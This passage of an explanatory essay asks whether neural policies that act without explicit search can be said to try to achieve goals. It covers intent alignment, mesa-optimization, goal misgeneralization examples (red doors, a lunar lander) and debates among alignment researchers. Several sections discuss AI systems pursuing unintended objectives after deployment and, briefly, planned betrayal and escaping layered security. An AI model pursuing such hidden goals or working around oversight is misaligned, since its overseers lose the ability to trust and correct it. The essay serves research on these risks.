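# Whether neural policies that act without explicit search can be said to try to achieve goals

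## What is an amortized policy, and why does it matter whether it is trying?

An amortized policy is a rule for acting, usually a neural network, that was optimized in advance, during training. The network turns what it observes into an action in a single pass of computation, without listing options or comparing their outcomes. Many such networks behave as if they had goals: they steer simulated robots to a target or play chess at grandmaster level. Whether they are trying to do anything is partly a philosophical question, but it also matters in practice, because one influential definition counts an AI as aligned if it is trying to do what the person it serves wants. Applying that definition to a network requires some view of what it would mean for a network to try.

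### Policies, rewards and frozen weights

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. In the basic loop described by the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an agent observes the current state of its environment at each time step and selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The reward is a number that is higher when things have gone the way the designer wanted. "Agent" is a technical term for whatever selects the actions, so a thermostat would count as one.

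A policy is an agent's rule for selecting actions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the standard definition, a mapping from states to actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability in each state. The definition doesn't specify how to compute the mapping, so a lookup table is a policy, and so is a chess engine that examines millions of positions before each move.

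Rewards often come late, so researchers usually multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) writes the value of following policy π from state s as

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and the 𝔼 stands for an average over whatever chance is involved. A reward on the very first step (t = 0) counts in full. One step later it counts γ, then γ², and so on. Training is a hunt for a policy whose value is as high as possible.

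The policy is now usually a neural network, which is a long formula containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a description of the state and, through many layers of multiplication and addition, turns it into an action or a probability for each action. This computation from input to output is called a forward pass. During training, the network acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Developers then freeze the weights. Reward normally plays no further part, because a frozen policy that does not receive reward as an input would act the same way even if nobody computed it.

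### Alignment as a matter of motive

Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, defined alignment in a way that makes trying important. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment."

Christiano's model is a human assistant who is doing their best for H. Such an assistant can misread an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. The assistant can even build an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one. None of this makes the assistant any less aligned, because Christiano means the word as a statement about motives, as distinct from knowledge or ability. Teach the assistant more about H and you get a better assistant, who is no more aligned than before. (What the assistant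 aims at is "whatever H wants", under that description, so an honest mistake about H's tastes doesn't count against it.)

A system's record of successes and failures doesn't prove whether it is aligned. A well-motivated system can fail, and a system with some other aim might do useful work for as long as the work serves that aim. Something else has to determine what the system was trying to do. With a human assistant, we can ask or rely on a lifetime's experience of people, but neither helps much with a network.

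Christiano calls his own definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it's unclear how to apply "intention", "incentive" or "motive" to an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's incentives with the objective that training optimized it for. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that humans have an incentive to maximize it. A newcomer would make the same mistake by concluding that an amortized policy must be trying to get reward because training selected it for reward. Christiano rejects that inference in 2018 but doesn't offer an alternative. He also allows that talk of alignment becomes less meaningful for very weak systems. If an assistant can't even recognize H, it may not make sense to ask whether it is aligned with H.

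In the 2021 interview, Christiano tells Filan that a system is misaligned if it's *not* trying to do what we want. Read literally, this definition counts a pocket calculator as misaligned because it isn't trying to do anything, and so puts it in the same category as an AI that wants to fill the future with paperclips. He surely had in mind systems that want something. But a network that maps observations straight to actions might be more like the calculator, and the definition gives no way to tell.

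### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) explains what such networks do differently by distinguishing two ways of getting good answers, direct and amortized optimization. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each new situation when it encounters it. The classic example is Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game program builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, uses it to choose one move, and then builds another tree for the next move. With enough computing time, the tree can go to any depth.

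Amortized optimization does the optimizing in advance. The system first gathers many cases with good solutions, then fits a function that maps cases to solutions. It handles a new case by applying that function. Reinforcement learning starts without a list of correct solutions, so its algorithms use substitutes, such as estimates of future reward, to decide how to adjust the function. Millidge classes most "model-free" reinforcement learning as amortized. Model-free methods learn a policy or a value estimate and never plan with a model of the world. He distinguishes the two kinds of optimizer because he expects them to differ in safety. He also allows that training an amortized policy might produce a network that runs its own internal search, which the literature calls a mesa-optimizer.

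The word "amortized" is borrowed from accounting, where it means spreading a cost out. According to *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022), the term entered the field through variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions. Amortization can save a lot of time. In an image model that Amos examined, the learned function produced solutions to 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

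Millidge wrote his formulas for statistical inference, and a commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* objected that they fit poorly with the prose, which is about choosing a response. Amos gives a pair that deals with policies directly. Let x be the present state, u an action, and Q(x, u) the total discounted reward to expect from taking u in x and carrying on from there. Direct optimization solves

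$$\pi^{*}(x) \in \arg\max_{u}\; Q(x,u)$$

In words: for *this* x, find the action u with the highest Q. The next state brings a new problem, and the system has to solve that one too. Amortized optimization solves

$$\theta^{*} \in \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\big[\,Q(x,\pi_\theta(x))\,\big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, π_θ(x) is the action the network gives in state x, and p(x) is how often state x occurs in training. The problem is to find the single setting of the weights whose actions score best on average over the states met in training. Training solves this problem once, usually only approximately. Afterwards the system only evaluates π_θ*(x), which involves neither Q nor any maximization.

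Both formulas contain the same Q, so they share a standard of success, but they apply the "arg max" to different things. The direct formula maximizes Q over actions at the moment of choice, while the amortized formula maximizes Q on average over weights, perhaps months earlier. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it maps a case to a solution without accessing the objective, and semi-amortized if it keeps accessing the objective while it refines an answer. An earlier paper by Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, draws the same contrast in the language of probability, between an objective that the system optimizes afresh for each data point and one that it optimizes over a whole dataset.

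An objective need not appear in the training either. An amortized policy can be produced by behavioural cloning, which fits a network to an expert's recorded actions, and Amos warns that this method assumes no knowledge of the expert's objective. In principle, cloning and reward-driven training could produce the same weights. Anyone who claimed that only the reward-trained network was trying to achieve a goal would then have to base the difference entirely on how the two networks were trained.

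### Most real systems mix the two

Pure cases are less common than one might expect from the formulas. Millidge cites AlphaGo and EfficientZero, which plan by tree search but rely on learned networks throughout. They use a learned policy to choose which moves to examine and a learned value estimate instead of playing each line out to the end.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well the learned half plays chess without search. They used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games (about 15 billion estimates), then trained networks of up to 270 million weights to predict those estimates. The largest reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the site Lichess. Nearly every new game includes positions that aren't in the training data, so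 the network can't be relying only on memorized positions. Search still adds a lot. In a tournament among programs, AlphaZero's policy network rated 1777 on its own, while the full program, with 400 simulations of tree search, rated 2470. For Leela Chess Zero, the figures were 2292 and 2858.

The player rated 2895 is a borderline case, though. Its network predicts how good a given move is, so to choose a move the program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. This compares options only one move deep, but it counts as explicit search on a strict reading of the term. Ruoss and colleagues call the player searchless because it never looks at future positions. They also trained networks that predict Stockfish's preferred move directly, and those are clearly amortized policies.

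Other hybrids combine planning and learned policies differently. In *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, Byravan et al. (2022) used a learned policy to suggest actions to a planner. They then showed that a policy could learn the planner's skill without any loss of performance, whereas the chess networks never quite matched Stockfish. The system in *Control as Hybrid Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) plans at the start of learning and becomes a model-free policy once it has enough data. In *LeFlow* (2026), a controller for simulated tasks, a learned generator produces a batch of plans at once, a learned model of the world predicts where each would lead, and the controller carries out the best one.

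There is also reason to think that some problems will always require search. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) cites a result that no general policy optimally solves every instance of Blocksworld, a classic block-stacking puzzle, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The paper instead proposes a policy that handles routine decisions without search and marks the ones that need it.

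Another commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* gives an example from language models. Suppose a developer has a model that scores answers by how much people would like them. The developer can generate many answers to a question, score them all and keep the best, which is direct optimization. Or the developer can use the scores to train the language model until its first answer tends to score well. Someone who sees only the answers may have trouble telling which method produced them.

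The same problem arises in robotics. *LePlanner* (2026), an amortized controller, reached its goals in 92 to 100 percent of trials on four benchmark tasks and beat a search-based planner running under the same protocol. According to the paper's evaluation, "Success alone does not separate an amortised planner from a search planner". On that account, the difference lies in how much computation each decision takes, which matters to engineers but is an odd basis for attributing a motive.

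### A corridor with five cells

In a simple example, a corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent can move left or right, but moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. No other step gives a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Start in cell 2. Going right, the agent enters cell 5 on its third step, so the discount applies twice and the reward is worth 0.9² = 0.81. If it goes left first and then turns round, it arrives on its fifth step, and the reward is worth 0.9⁴, about 0.66. The same sum for every cell, assuming that the agent heads straight for cell 5 after its first step, gives the values of Q:

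| Starting cell | Go right | Go left first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

A planner using the first formula computes 0.81 and 0.66 in cell 2 and goes right because 0.81 is larger. In cell 3 it applies the formula again.

The second formula compares whole rules. If the four starting cells come up equally often, "always go right" averages about 0.86. A rule that goes right everywhere except in cell 1 averages about 0.84, so training should favour "always go right". If cell 1 never came up in training, the two rules would tie. Once training has settled on "always go right", the agent needs to store only that rule. It has no map of the corridor, no number for the reward and no reference to cell 5.

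In the corridor, the planner and the stored rule make the same move from every cell. Are both trying to reach cell 5?

It seems natural to say that the planner is trying. Intuitions about the stored rule conflict. A marble on a sloping floor also ends up in the lowest corner, and few people would say that it was trying to get there. But people follow stored rules much of the time. According to cognitive science research that Millidge draws on, people respond in an almost wholly amortized way when a task is familiar, and plan when it is new and hard and they have the energy. A commuter who walks home deep in thought, taking each turn by habit, is still trying to get home in the ordinary sense. That may be because the commuter, unlike the stored rule, could stop and plan if the road were closed.

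On one view, trying requires search. The planner is then trying to reach cell 5 and the rule isn't, however similar their behaviour, and most amortized policies aren't trying either unless they turn out to search internally. A second view treats trying as a pattern in behaviour, so anything that gets to cell 5 from anywhere in the corridor is trying to get there, and the planner's arithmetic is only one way to produce that pattern. A third view falls between these and requires something in the policy to represent the goal and guide its actions, even if the policy never compares options. The rule "always go right" contains no such representation, but a network trained on thousands of corridors, with the reward in a different cell each time, might.

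## Does having a goal require searching for ways to reach it?

The best-known definition that ties goals to search comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which examines what happens when training produces a network that is itself an optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system.

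The definition requires a search and a represented objective. A planning program has both, and so does a learning algorithm, which searches possible settings of a network's weights for ones that score well. In the five-cell corridor, the planner that calculates 0.81 and 0.66 and picks the larger is an optimizer, but the stored rule "always go right" isn't.

### Bottle caps and plants

On this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no algorithm. The optimizer was the person who looked through possible designs until one held water. They say the cap has a purpose, because somebody optimized it to do something, but no goal, because it doesn't optimize for anything itself. Most networks that classify images also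 have a purpose but no goal in this sense.

The paper also gives an example from evolution, which, roughly speaking, selects organisms for reproductive fitness. According to the paper, most organisms, such as plants, are not "trying" to achieve anything. They carry out heuristics (rules of thumb) that evolution selected in advance. Humans have plenty of heuristics too, but their brains also run goal-directed optimization, which is how people came to do things as new to evolution as building computers.

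An amortized policy with no internal search is in the same category as plants, because it applies heuristics that training selected. The original puts "trying" in quotation marks, so perhaps the word can't support a strong conclusion, but the implication is that such a policy isn't trying to do anything, however well it performs.

### Three objectives

The paper's vocabulary is now standard. The training algorithm is the "base optimizer", and it selects a network according to the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually expected reward. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in its own search is its mesa-objective. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because a mesa-optimizer is one level below the training algorithm. The behavioral objective is the one that a system's behaviour appears to optimize. More formally,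 it is what a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers objectives from behaviour, would recover.

One of the paper's examples separates the three. Suppose that a training algorithm rewards an agent for reaching a door in a maze, and that every door in the training mazes happens to be red. Two objectives then fit the training equally well:

$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reached a door, } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

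$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reached something red, } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose also that training produced a mesa-optimizer whose internal search scores plans by whether they end at something red. The base objective is to reach a door, and the mesa-objective is to reach something red. In the training mazes, no observer could tell from the agent's behavior which objective it serves. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent walks past a door to a red object, which shows that its behavioral objective is to reach something red. Researchers have since run experiments much like this with real networks.

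The mesa-objective determines how the system behaves after training, because the base objective is used only during training. The "inner alignment problem", as Hubinger and colleagues call it, is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The "outer alignment problem" is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended.

A system that runs no search has no mesa-objective. It does have a behavioral objective, but so does any object, even a brick, because one can always write down an objective that equals 1 if the object does what it actually does and 0 otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues think a meaningful behavioral objective is more likely in an optimizer, because its outputs have been systematically selected to score well.

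In a footnote, they concede that this reasoning assumes search gives a system enough structure for its objective to be coherent. This matters because they are ultimately worried about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They consider the assumption reasonable but write that it is unclear whether search is necessary, or whether it is sufficient. If it isn't necessary, a network could push the world steadily in one direction without ever weighing two plans against each other, and the comparison with plants would not be reassuring.

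### The case for looking inside

In a 2021 interview with Filan on AXRP, Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, defended defining optimizers by their internals, even though the danger lies in what a system does. Two networks, one running a search and the other a bundle of heuristics, could behave identically throughout training but may behave very differently in a new situation. Because both score the same in training, their performance doesn't determine which one you get. That depends on the "inductive biases" of the training process, meaning its tendency to produce some kinds of network rather than others that would do equally well. To estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer, Hubinger argued, researchers need to know what an optimizer looks like inside, and in particular how simple it is.

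Filan pressed Hubinger on this, pointing out that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, selects mostly on behaviour, and that researchers could say very little about what networks do internally. Filan suggested it would be easier to predict that training yields things that *behave* as if they optimized the objective. Hubinger agreed that little was known about networks' internals, but thought a purely behavioural description left out the difference that matters, which is how the network will generalize.

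Inspecting a program's internals can also mislead. Filan described a badly written maze-solving program with a variable called "my_utility", which stands for the length of the path, and another called "my_maximizer", to which the programmer has mistakenly assigned a function that minimizes. Anyone who read the labels would conclude that the program was looking for long paths, but it finds the shortest one. Hubinger replied that the real mesa-objective is the negative of the labelled one. So a program's objective depends both on the quantity stored where an objective should be and on how the rest of the program uses that quantity.

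Hubinger's most telling example was OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. The agents plainly had a behavioral objective, which was to win, but he guessed that they had no very coherent internal objective and were mostly a collection of heuristics that training had selected for winning. People see that such a system looks as if it is trying to win and conclude that it must actually be trying to win, an inference he called "potentially fraught with errors." He also guessed that most systems of the time were not mesa-optimizers, but admitted that nobody had the tools to check.

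If he was right about OpenAI Five, the definition puts it in the same class as the image classifier, even though it was one of the most competent policies of its day.

### An agent that looks like a key-maximizer

Matthew Barnett objected to the definition within months of the paper's publication. He argued that it excludes humans, the paper's own standard example of mesa-optimizers, because most of what people do involves no explicit optimization. Barnett suggested that the brain usually considers three or four alternatives at most when making a decision, so heuristics have already excluded most options before any selection starts. He also doubted that the brain compares those few alternatives against an explicit objective function. By "explicit" he meant something that an investigator could extract without much trouble, and he predicted that nobody would extract a coherent reward function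 from a human brain.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected that terrorists who plan an attack surely search through plans for ones that would succeed. Barnett granted that listing options with their costs and picking the cheapest would count as search, but he was talking about ordinary behaviour, like walking around, looking for food or working at a job.

His other objection concerned networks. Barnett had designed a simple environment called Chests and Keys, in which an agent moves around a grid, collecting keys and using them to open chests. Suppose reinforcement learning trains a small feedforward network there (one that computes straight from input to output, with no loops or memory). Going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward, so the network learns to output whichever move brings the agent closer to it. To an observer, the agent appears to want as many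 keys as possible and to choose its moves accordingly.

Barnett argued that a maze-solving agent need not search internally. A policy that follows the wall until a key comes into view and then heads toward it would do well in many mazes. The only selection happens at the output, where the program takes the move with the highest number. The agent is therefore not a mesa-optimizer, and so by definition it has no mesa-objective. Yet if someone moved it to a place where keys were useless, it would go on competently collecting them, which is the sort of failure that the theory of mesa-optimization was supposed to explain.

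Barnett proposed using the term "malign generalization" instead, which he credited to Hjalmar Wijk. It applies when a system trained on one objective does something else after deployment that is worse than failing completely. The definition doesn't require the system to search or to have goals.

At this stage, Hubinger thought that all the models he worried about most would do some kind of search internally, at least to the extent that humans do. He was uncertain about this, but he saw a practical advantage if it was true, because researchers might then be able to separate a model's objective from its search machinery and inspect the objective.

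### The lunar lander

Wei Dai had asked for a realistic example of malign generalization without mesa-optimization, and in 2020 Barnett tried to give one. He described a "switch-case agent," which is one large switch statement, meaning code that runs different instructions in different cases. The agent works out what state the world is in, performs the action sequence stored for that state, and repeats.

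His illustration uses a simple simulator in which an agent has to land a spacecraft on the moon. A patch of ground is really a landing pad if it has a flag on each side, but the landing pad is always red during training, and the agent learns to go by the colour. It might follow these rules: if red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45 percent and the right at 50; if it is to the right, swap the two settings; if it is directly below, run both at 35. If the agent is then placed somewhere with a blue landing pad and a red crater, it flies smoothly to the crater.

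Barnett noticed that we can describe the lander in his example either as mistaken about where the pad is, or as correctly locating red ground but having the wrong goal. Both descriptions fit, and nothing in the thruster settings favours either. This makes it hard to apply Christiano's definition of alignment, which sharply distinguishes an honest mistake from a wrong motive.

To answer the objection that nothing so simple could be dangerous, Barnett imagined a far more capable version. Its outer loop is still a switch statement, but the cases call powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems or one that finds the fastest route to Paris. Some of these subroutines might search, and those searches work correctly. If the agent flies to the wrong place, the fault is in the outer switch statement, which nobody could sensibly call a search.

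Hubinger replied that the larger agent is an optimizer whose objective depends on a switch statement, so it fits the mesa-optimization framework well. He accepted that simple systems could generalize their abilities without generalizing the intended objective. But he thought, with some uncertainty, that a system would need real optimization to have abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk.

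Barnett answered with an analogy. Suppose somebody tells you to flip a coin and become a doctor if it lands heads or a lawyer if it lands tails. It is simpler and more accurate to say that you are following a rule with two cases than to say that you are maximizing the probability of being a doctor in worlds where the coin lands heads and of being a lawyer in the others, although one could say either. He thought this mattered in practice because a tool for inspecting networks that assumes a single well-defined objective would fail on an agent built out of nested special cases.

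Hubinger thought that an objective made of separate pieces is still an objective, and that a switch statement is easy to read. He was more worried about a system whose objective keeps changing in a feedback loop with its own optimization, as humans seem to do. Barnett thought that talk of an objective eventually becomes empty once it has enough special cases, since one could equally say that a calculator maximizes the probability of its own outputs. "Risks from Learned Optimization", on which Hubinger was lead author, makes the same point about a bottle cap.

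Hubinger and Barnett each have a point, but about different versions of the lander. Hubinger's reply fits the large agent, which runs real searches and has a switch that selects their objective. It doesn't fit the small one with three thruster settings, which runs no searches that an objective could govern. But Barnett's calculator comparison seems too strong for the small one. "Goes to red ground" is shorter than the list of rules and would let an observer guess where the craft will land on unfamiliar terrain. Describing a calculator as a maximizer does nothing similar. So the small lander has a meaningful behavioral objective but no search. The 2019 footnote left open whether that combination was possible.

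### Keeping the gap and dropping the search

Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's five authors, sympathized with Barnett and separated two claims that the paper combines. He was happy to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimizers. He wanted to keep the claim that an agent's goals, however they are best described, will in general differ from the reward used in training. That claim explains *why* a capable system might do something terrible after deployment, whereas the term "malign generalization" only names the event.

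Mikulik responded to the worry that talk of goals was premature without a good theory of them. He argued that any theory ought to allow a distinction between what a system aims at and the criterion that selected it. Even the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat a system as having goals whenever doing so helps to predict it, allows this distinction. Barnett thought this case was simple, because redefining "optimizer" to refer to an interpretation of behaviour would automatically separate goal from reward. Mikulik didn't want to settle the nature of goals so quickly. He doubted that goals were only a matter of interpretation, because neuroscientists can study how motivation works in the brain and people experience their own goals directly.

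Mikulik's proposal works well for the key-collecting agent. We can say that training rewarded one thing and the agent pursues another without any theory of how the agent works inside. But the proposal leaves "pursues" undefined. Someone who doubts that a feedforward network has goals at all will not accept that it has the wrong ones, so the proposal narrows the question of what a goal is without answering it.

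Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, defined a system's objective through the intentional stance and described the risk as the possibility that a system's capabilities generalize while its objective doesn't. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense. He complained that the paper's readers tended to worry about the most specific possibility, a network with an explicit objective and a search, when they should worry about a broader one, a network that competently pursues something unintended by whatever means. Mikulik largely agreed, and admitted that he usually meant this broader possibility when he said "mesa-optimizer", even though the official definition was narrower. Shah had talked to Barnett just before Barnett wrote his first objection, and warned readers not to count their views as independent evidence.

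### Prisoners who plan for an hour a day

Steven Byrnes thought that Barnett was wrong to ask whether humans are optimizers *on the whole*, and he imagined three prisoners to explain why. Alice thinks only about escape, and everything she does, including eating and making friends, is meant to help her get out. Carol would walk out if she found a door open, but she makes no plans and spends her days reading and talking to people. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on his escape, partly by watching the guards and partly by sitting quietly in his cell before he goes to sleep, thinking hard about how to get out.

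Bob's psychology is much more like Carol's than like that of Alice, who is unrealistically exaggerated, but for the prison's architect, Bob is like Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90 percent reliable. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. That calculation doesn't apply to Bob, because he will look for a way to make all five fail at once. Alice would find one sooner, but only by a modest factor.

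Byrnes concluded that the useful question is whether *any* substantial part of a system's behaviour is explicit optimization for a bad goal. Even if very little of our behaviour is explicit optimization, as Barnett insisted, that part could still account for most of the danger. Shah replied that the definition of mesa-optimization affects the remedies but not the risk. A tool that looks for an explicit objective in a network's weights might work on Alice, but he didn't expect it to work on Bob, who would be just as hard to hold.

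Bob's case also bears on the commuter who walks home by habit but could stop and plan if the road were closed. On AXRP, Filan told Hubinger that much of what he does is instinct, habit or carrying out things already in his calendar, and asked whether he is a mesa-optimizer and remains one while on autopilot. Hubinger thought so. He said that comparing every option before every movement would take far too much computation, but that people change their heuristics through careful planning, which is enough to make them mesa-optimizers of a sort, though not central examples.

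This argument lets habits count as part of trying if the same system sometimes searches. A fully amortized policy never searches, so the argument doesn't show that it tries. Such a policy is more like Carol, who makes no plans but still has a preference about the door.

### Search and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, traced much of the confusion to the word "optimization", which he thought people use for two different things. A selection process can try out many options, get feedback on how good each one is, and output the best. Only the final output matters. Control is different because the system gets a single attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and steering and follows exactly one path. It can't go back and fly a better one, so every adjustment counts. (He later found himself tempted to say "search" instead of "selection".)

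The 2019 paper counts only selection as optimization, and Demski wasn't sure that it should. It makes sense not to worry about bottle caps, he wrote, but the same definition excludes much more powerful things. He set out a series of examples:

| System | What it does | Does it search? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Does one job, with no real sensors or moving parts | No |
| Thermostat | Senses the temperature and corrects it | No |
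| Plant | Achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, with no apparent representation of a target | No |
| Guided missile | May model the target's location and compute a course by formula | Probably not |
| Chess program | Plays one game, in which every move counts, by examining many possible moves | Yes |

The missile is the hard case for anyone who equates having a goal with searching. Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work, but suppose that one has a simple model of the world, represents its target position, and calculates its steering from a formula. It then contains an objective and reasons about how to achieve it, but it has no goal under the 2019 definition because it never generates and compares different courses. In his view, systems start to resemble agents somewhere before the chess program.

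A trained policy usually involves both selection and control. The training algorithm selects by trying out settings of the weights. The frozen policy controls, because each action changes what happens next and the policy can't undo it. Demski notes that people very often produce good controllers through search, and that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. But one can judge a controller by its effects, regardless of how it works inside, and by that standard a policy without search may still count as a strong optimizer.

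He did think that search affected the danger. A controller that never searches could be severely misaligned, but he didn't expect it to explicitly plan a betrayal, behaving well until it had the chance to cause harm. He was tentative about this because nobody understood mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident.

His post also bears on whether search is sufficient for a coherent objective. A commenter pointed out that a system searches within its own model of the world. If that model is badly wrong, the system can search for plans without steering anything in its actual surroundings. Search alone guarantees only that the system has a goal in the sense of something it uses to score its plans.

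Demski himself acknowledged that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. A chess program looks like a controller when we ask how it plays against an opponent, and like a selection process when we ask how it searches its tree of moves.

### A grandmaster with one second to move

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* uses an analogy from chess to question the assumption, made in the debate so far, that a network either searches or doesn't. A grandmaster with one second to choose a move has no time to compare the alternatives systematically and relies on heuristics. Years of play, including many long sessions of working through variations, shaped those heuristics. The choice approximates the result of a search and is a consequence of past searches, but the grandmaster isn't searching at that moment.

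According to the post, this is roughly what to expect in a trained network. It gives several reasons to doubt that a network would contain anything as clean as Monte Carlo tree search. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a fixed number of steps. Tree search repeats one operation, but a feedforward network can't reuse a layer, so it would have to learn a separate copy of the operation in each one. If a network with n layers could manage only n steps of tree search, it would probably do better to use the layers for heuristics. Heuristics also work well in practice. The post cites a rating of 3055 for the Go program AlphaGo Zero with its tree search switched off, above the best human players.

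The post concludes that search inside networks will be messy and a matter of degree. Networks will combine heuristics with fragments of search, and more capable ones will search more, so there would be no clear point at which models become mesa-optimizers. The post even suggests that it may not be meaningful to ask whether language models "truly" do mesa-optimization, because almost anything qualifies on a loose enough reading. For example, the attention layers of a language model scan many inputs and give more weight to some, which might technically count as search. The post argues that the important question for safety is whether a system can make long-term plans.

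One commenter objected that repeating an operation across layers may not be so wasteful if a general search routine would help with many different tasks. Another cited a 2022 experiment by Garg and colleagues, in which 12-layer networks similar to language models received a few examples of an unknown function and had to predict its values on new inputs. They did about as well as a small network trained by gradient descent on the same examples for 5,000 steps. That looks like some sort of optimization within a forward pass, though those defending the post considered the evidence inconclusive.

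The argument from fixed depth also applies only to a single pass. A language model that writes out its reasoning, as leading models now routinely do, runs many passes and reads what it has written as it goes. The post acknowledges that this makes fairly complicated planning possible. Such a model might carry out a search in its written reasoning even if no single pass contains one.

### Words and predictions

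Evidence can't settle some of these disputes, because they are about how to use the words "optimizer" and "goal". Barnett and Hubinger could both read every line of the switch-case agent's program, agree about where it would land, and still disagree about whether it had an objective. The same is true of the disputes about the missile's goal and about whether a grandmaster is optimizing during that one second. The choice of words matters here because Christiano's definition of alignment depends on "trying", which is open to the same kind of disagreement. Someone who reserves "trying" for systems that search will find no motive to assess in the lander, while someone who follows Shah will say that it was trying to reach red ground.

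Other disagreements are about what networks will do, and the most important is whether heuristics alone can make a system dangerously capable. Hubinger thinks they probably can't, while Shah and Barnett think they might. OpenAI Five and the chess networks somewhat support Shah and Barnett, since they played well with no search built into their policies. But they played games they had trained on, and Hubinger's claim is about abilities that hold up in unfamiliar conditions, so their success can't refute it.

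The parties also disagree about whether training will produce search. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the 2019 paper, suggests that it depends on the task. A few simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training has no need to produce search there, whereas search seems to have helped humans survive on the savanna. Hubinger adds that search can compress a complicated policy into a simpler one and that it generalizes well. A critic replied that it generalizes well only if the system can correctly identify its options, their consequences and how good those consequences are. Shah expects training to favor heuristics because they need less computation. That argument has become harder to assess since developers found that models answer better when they use more computation first, although the extra computation comes from running many passes and reveals little about what happens within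 one.

Hubinger hoped that researchers could look inside a network, separate its objective from the rest, and read it. Barnett expected a tool for doing this to fail on agents made of special cases. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that a network trained on the knapsack problem (choosing which items to pack under a weight limit) will not rediscover the standard algorithms for it, and that networks that solve mazes or play chess won't contain a clean search either. It also predicts that a general-purpose language model will use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could in theory play both.

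## Do networks trained without a planner learn to plan inside?

We can't tell whether a policy searches just from how it was trained. Reinforcement learning favours weights that lead to rewarded actions, whatever computation those weights carry out, so a network with no built-in planner may have learned to plan. If it has, calling it an amortized policy describes its training but not what it does when it acts. The claim that a policy acts without explicit search therefore needs evidence about what happens inside the network.

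The simplest evidence of a hidden plan is being able to read the agent's future moves from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Investigators usually do this with a probe, a small model that learns to extract one piece of information from those numbers. Decoding alone proves little, because an agent that follows the rule "always go right" in the five-cell corridor has perfectly predictable future moves and no plan. Stronger evidence comes from editing the activations that seem to encode the plan and seeing whether the agent carries out the edited version. Another test is to give the network extra computation, since a planner should find better plans with more time, while a stored rule gives the same answer however often it runs on the same input.

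A network could pass all these tests without searching. It might work out a single sequence of future moves and act on it without comparing it with any other. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The 2019 definition of an optimizer requires both search and an objective represented inside the system, so a network that has a plan doesn't necessarily meet it.

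### The Sokoban agents

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Most of this research uses a version with four boxes and a playable area of eight squares by eight.

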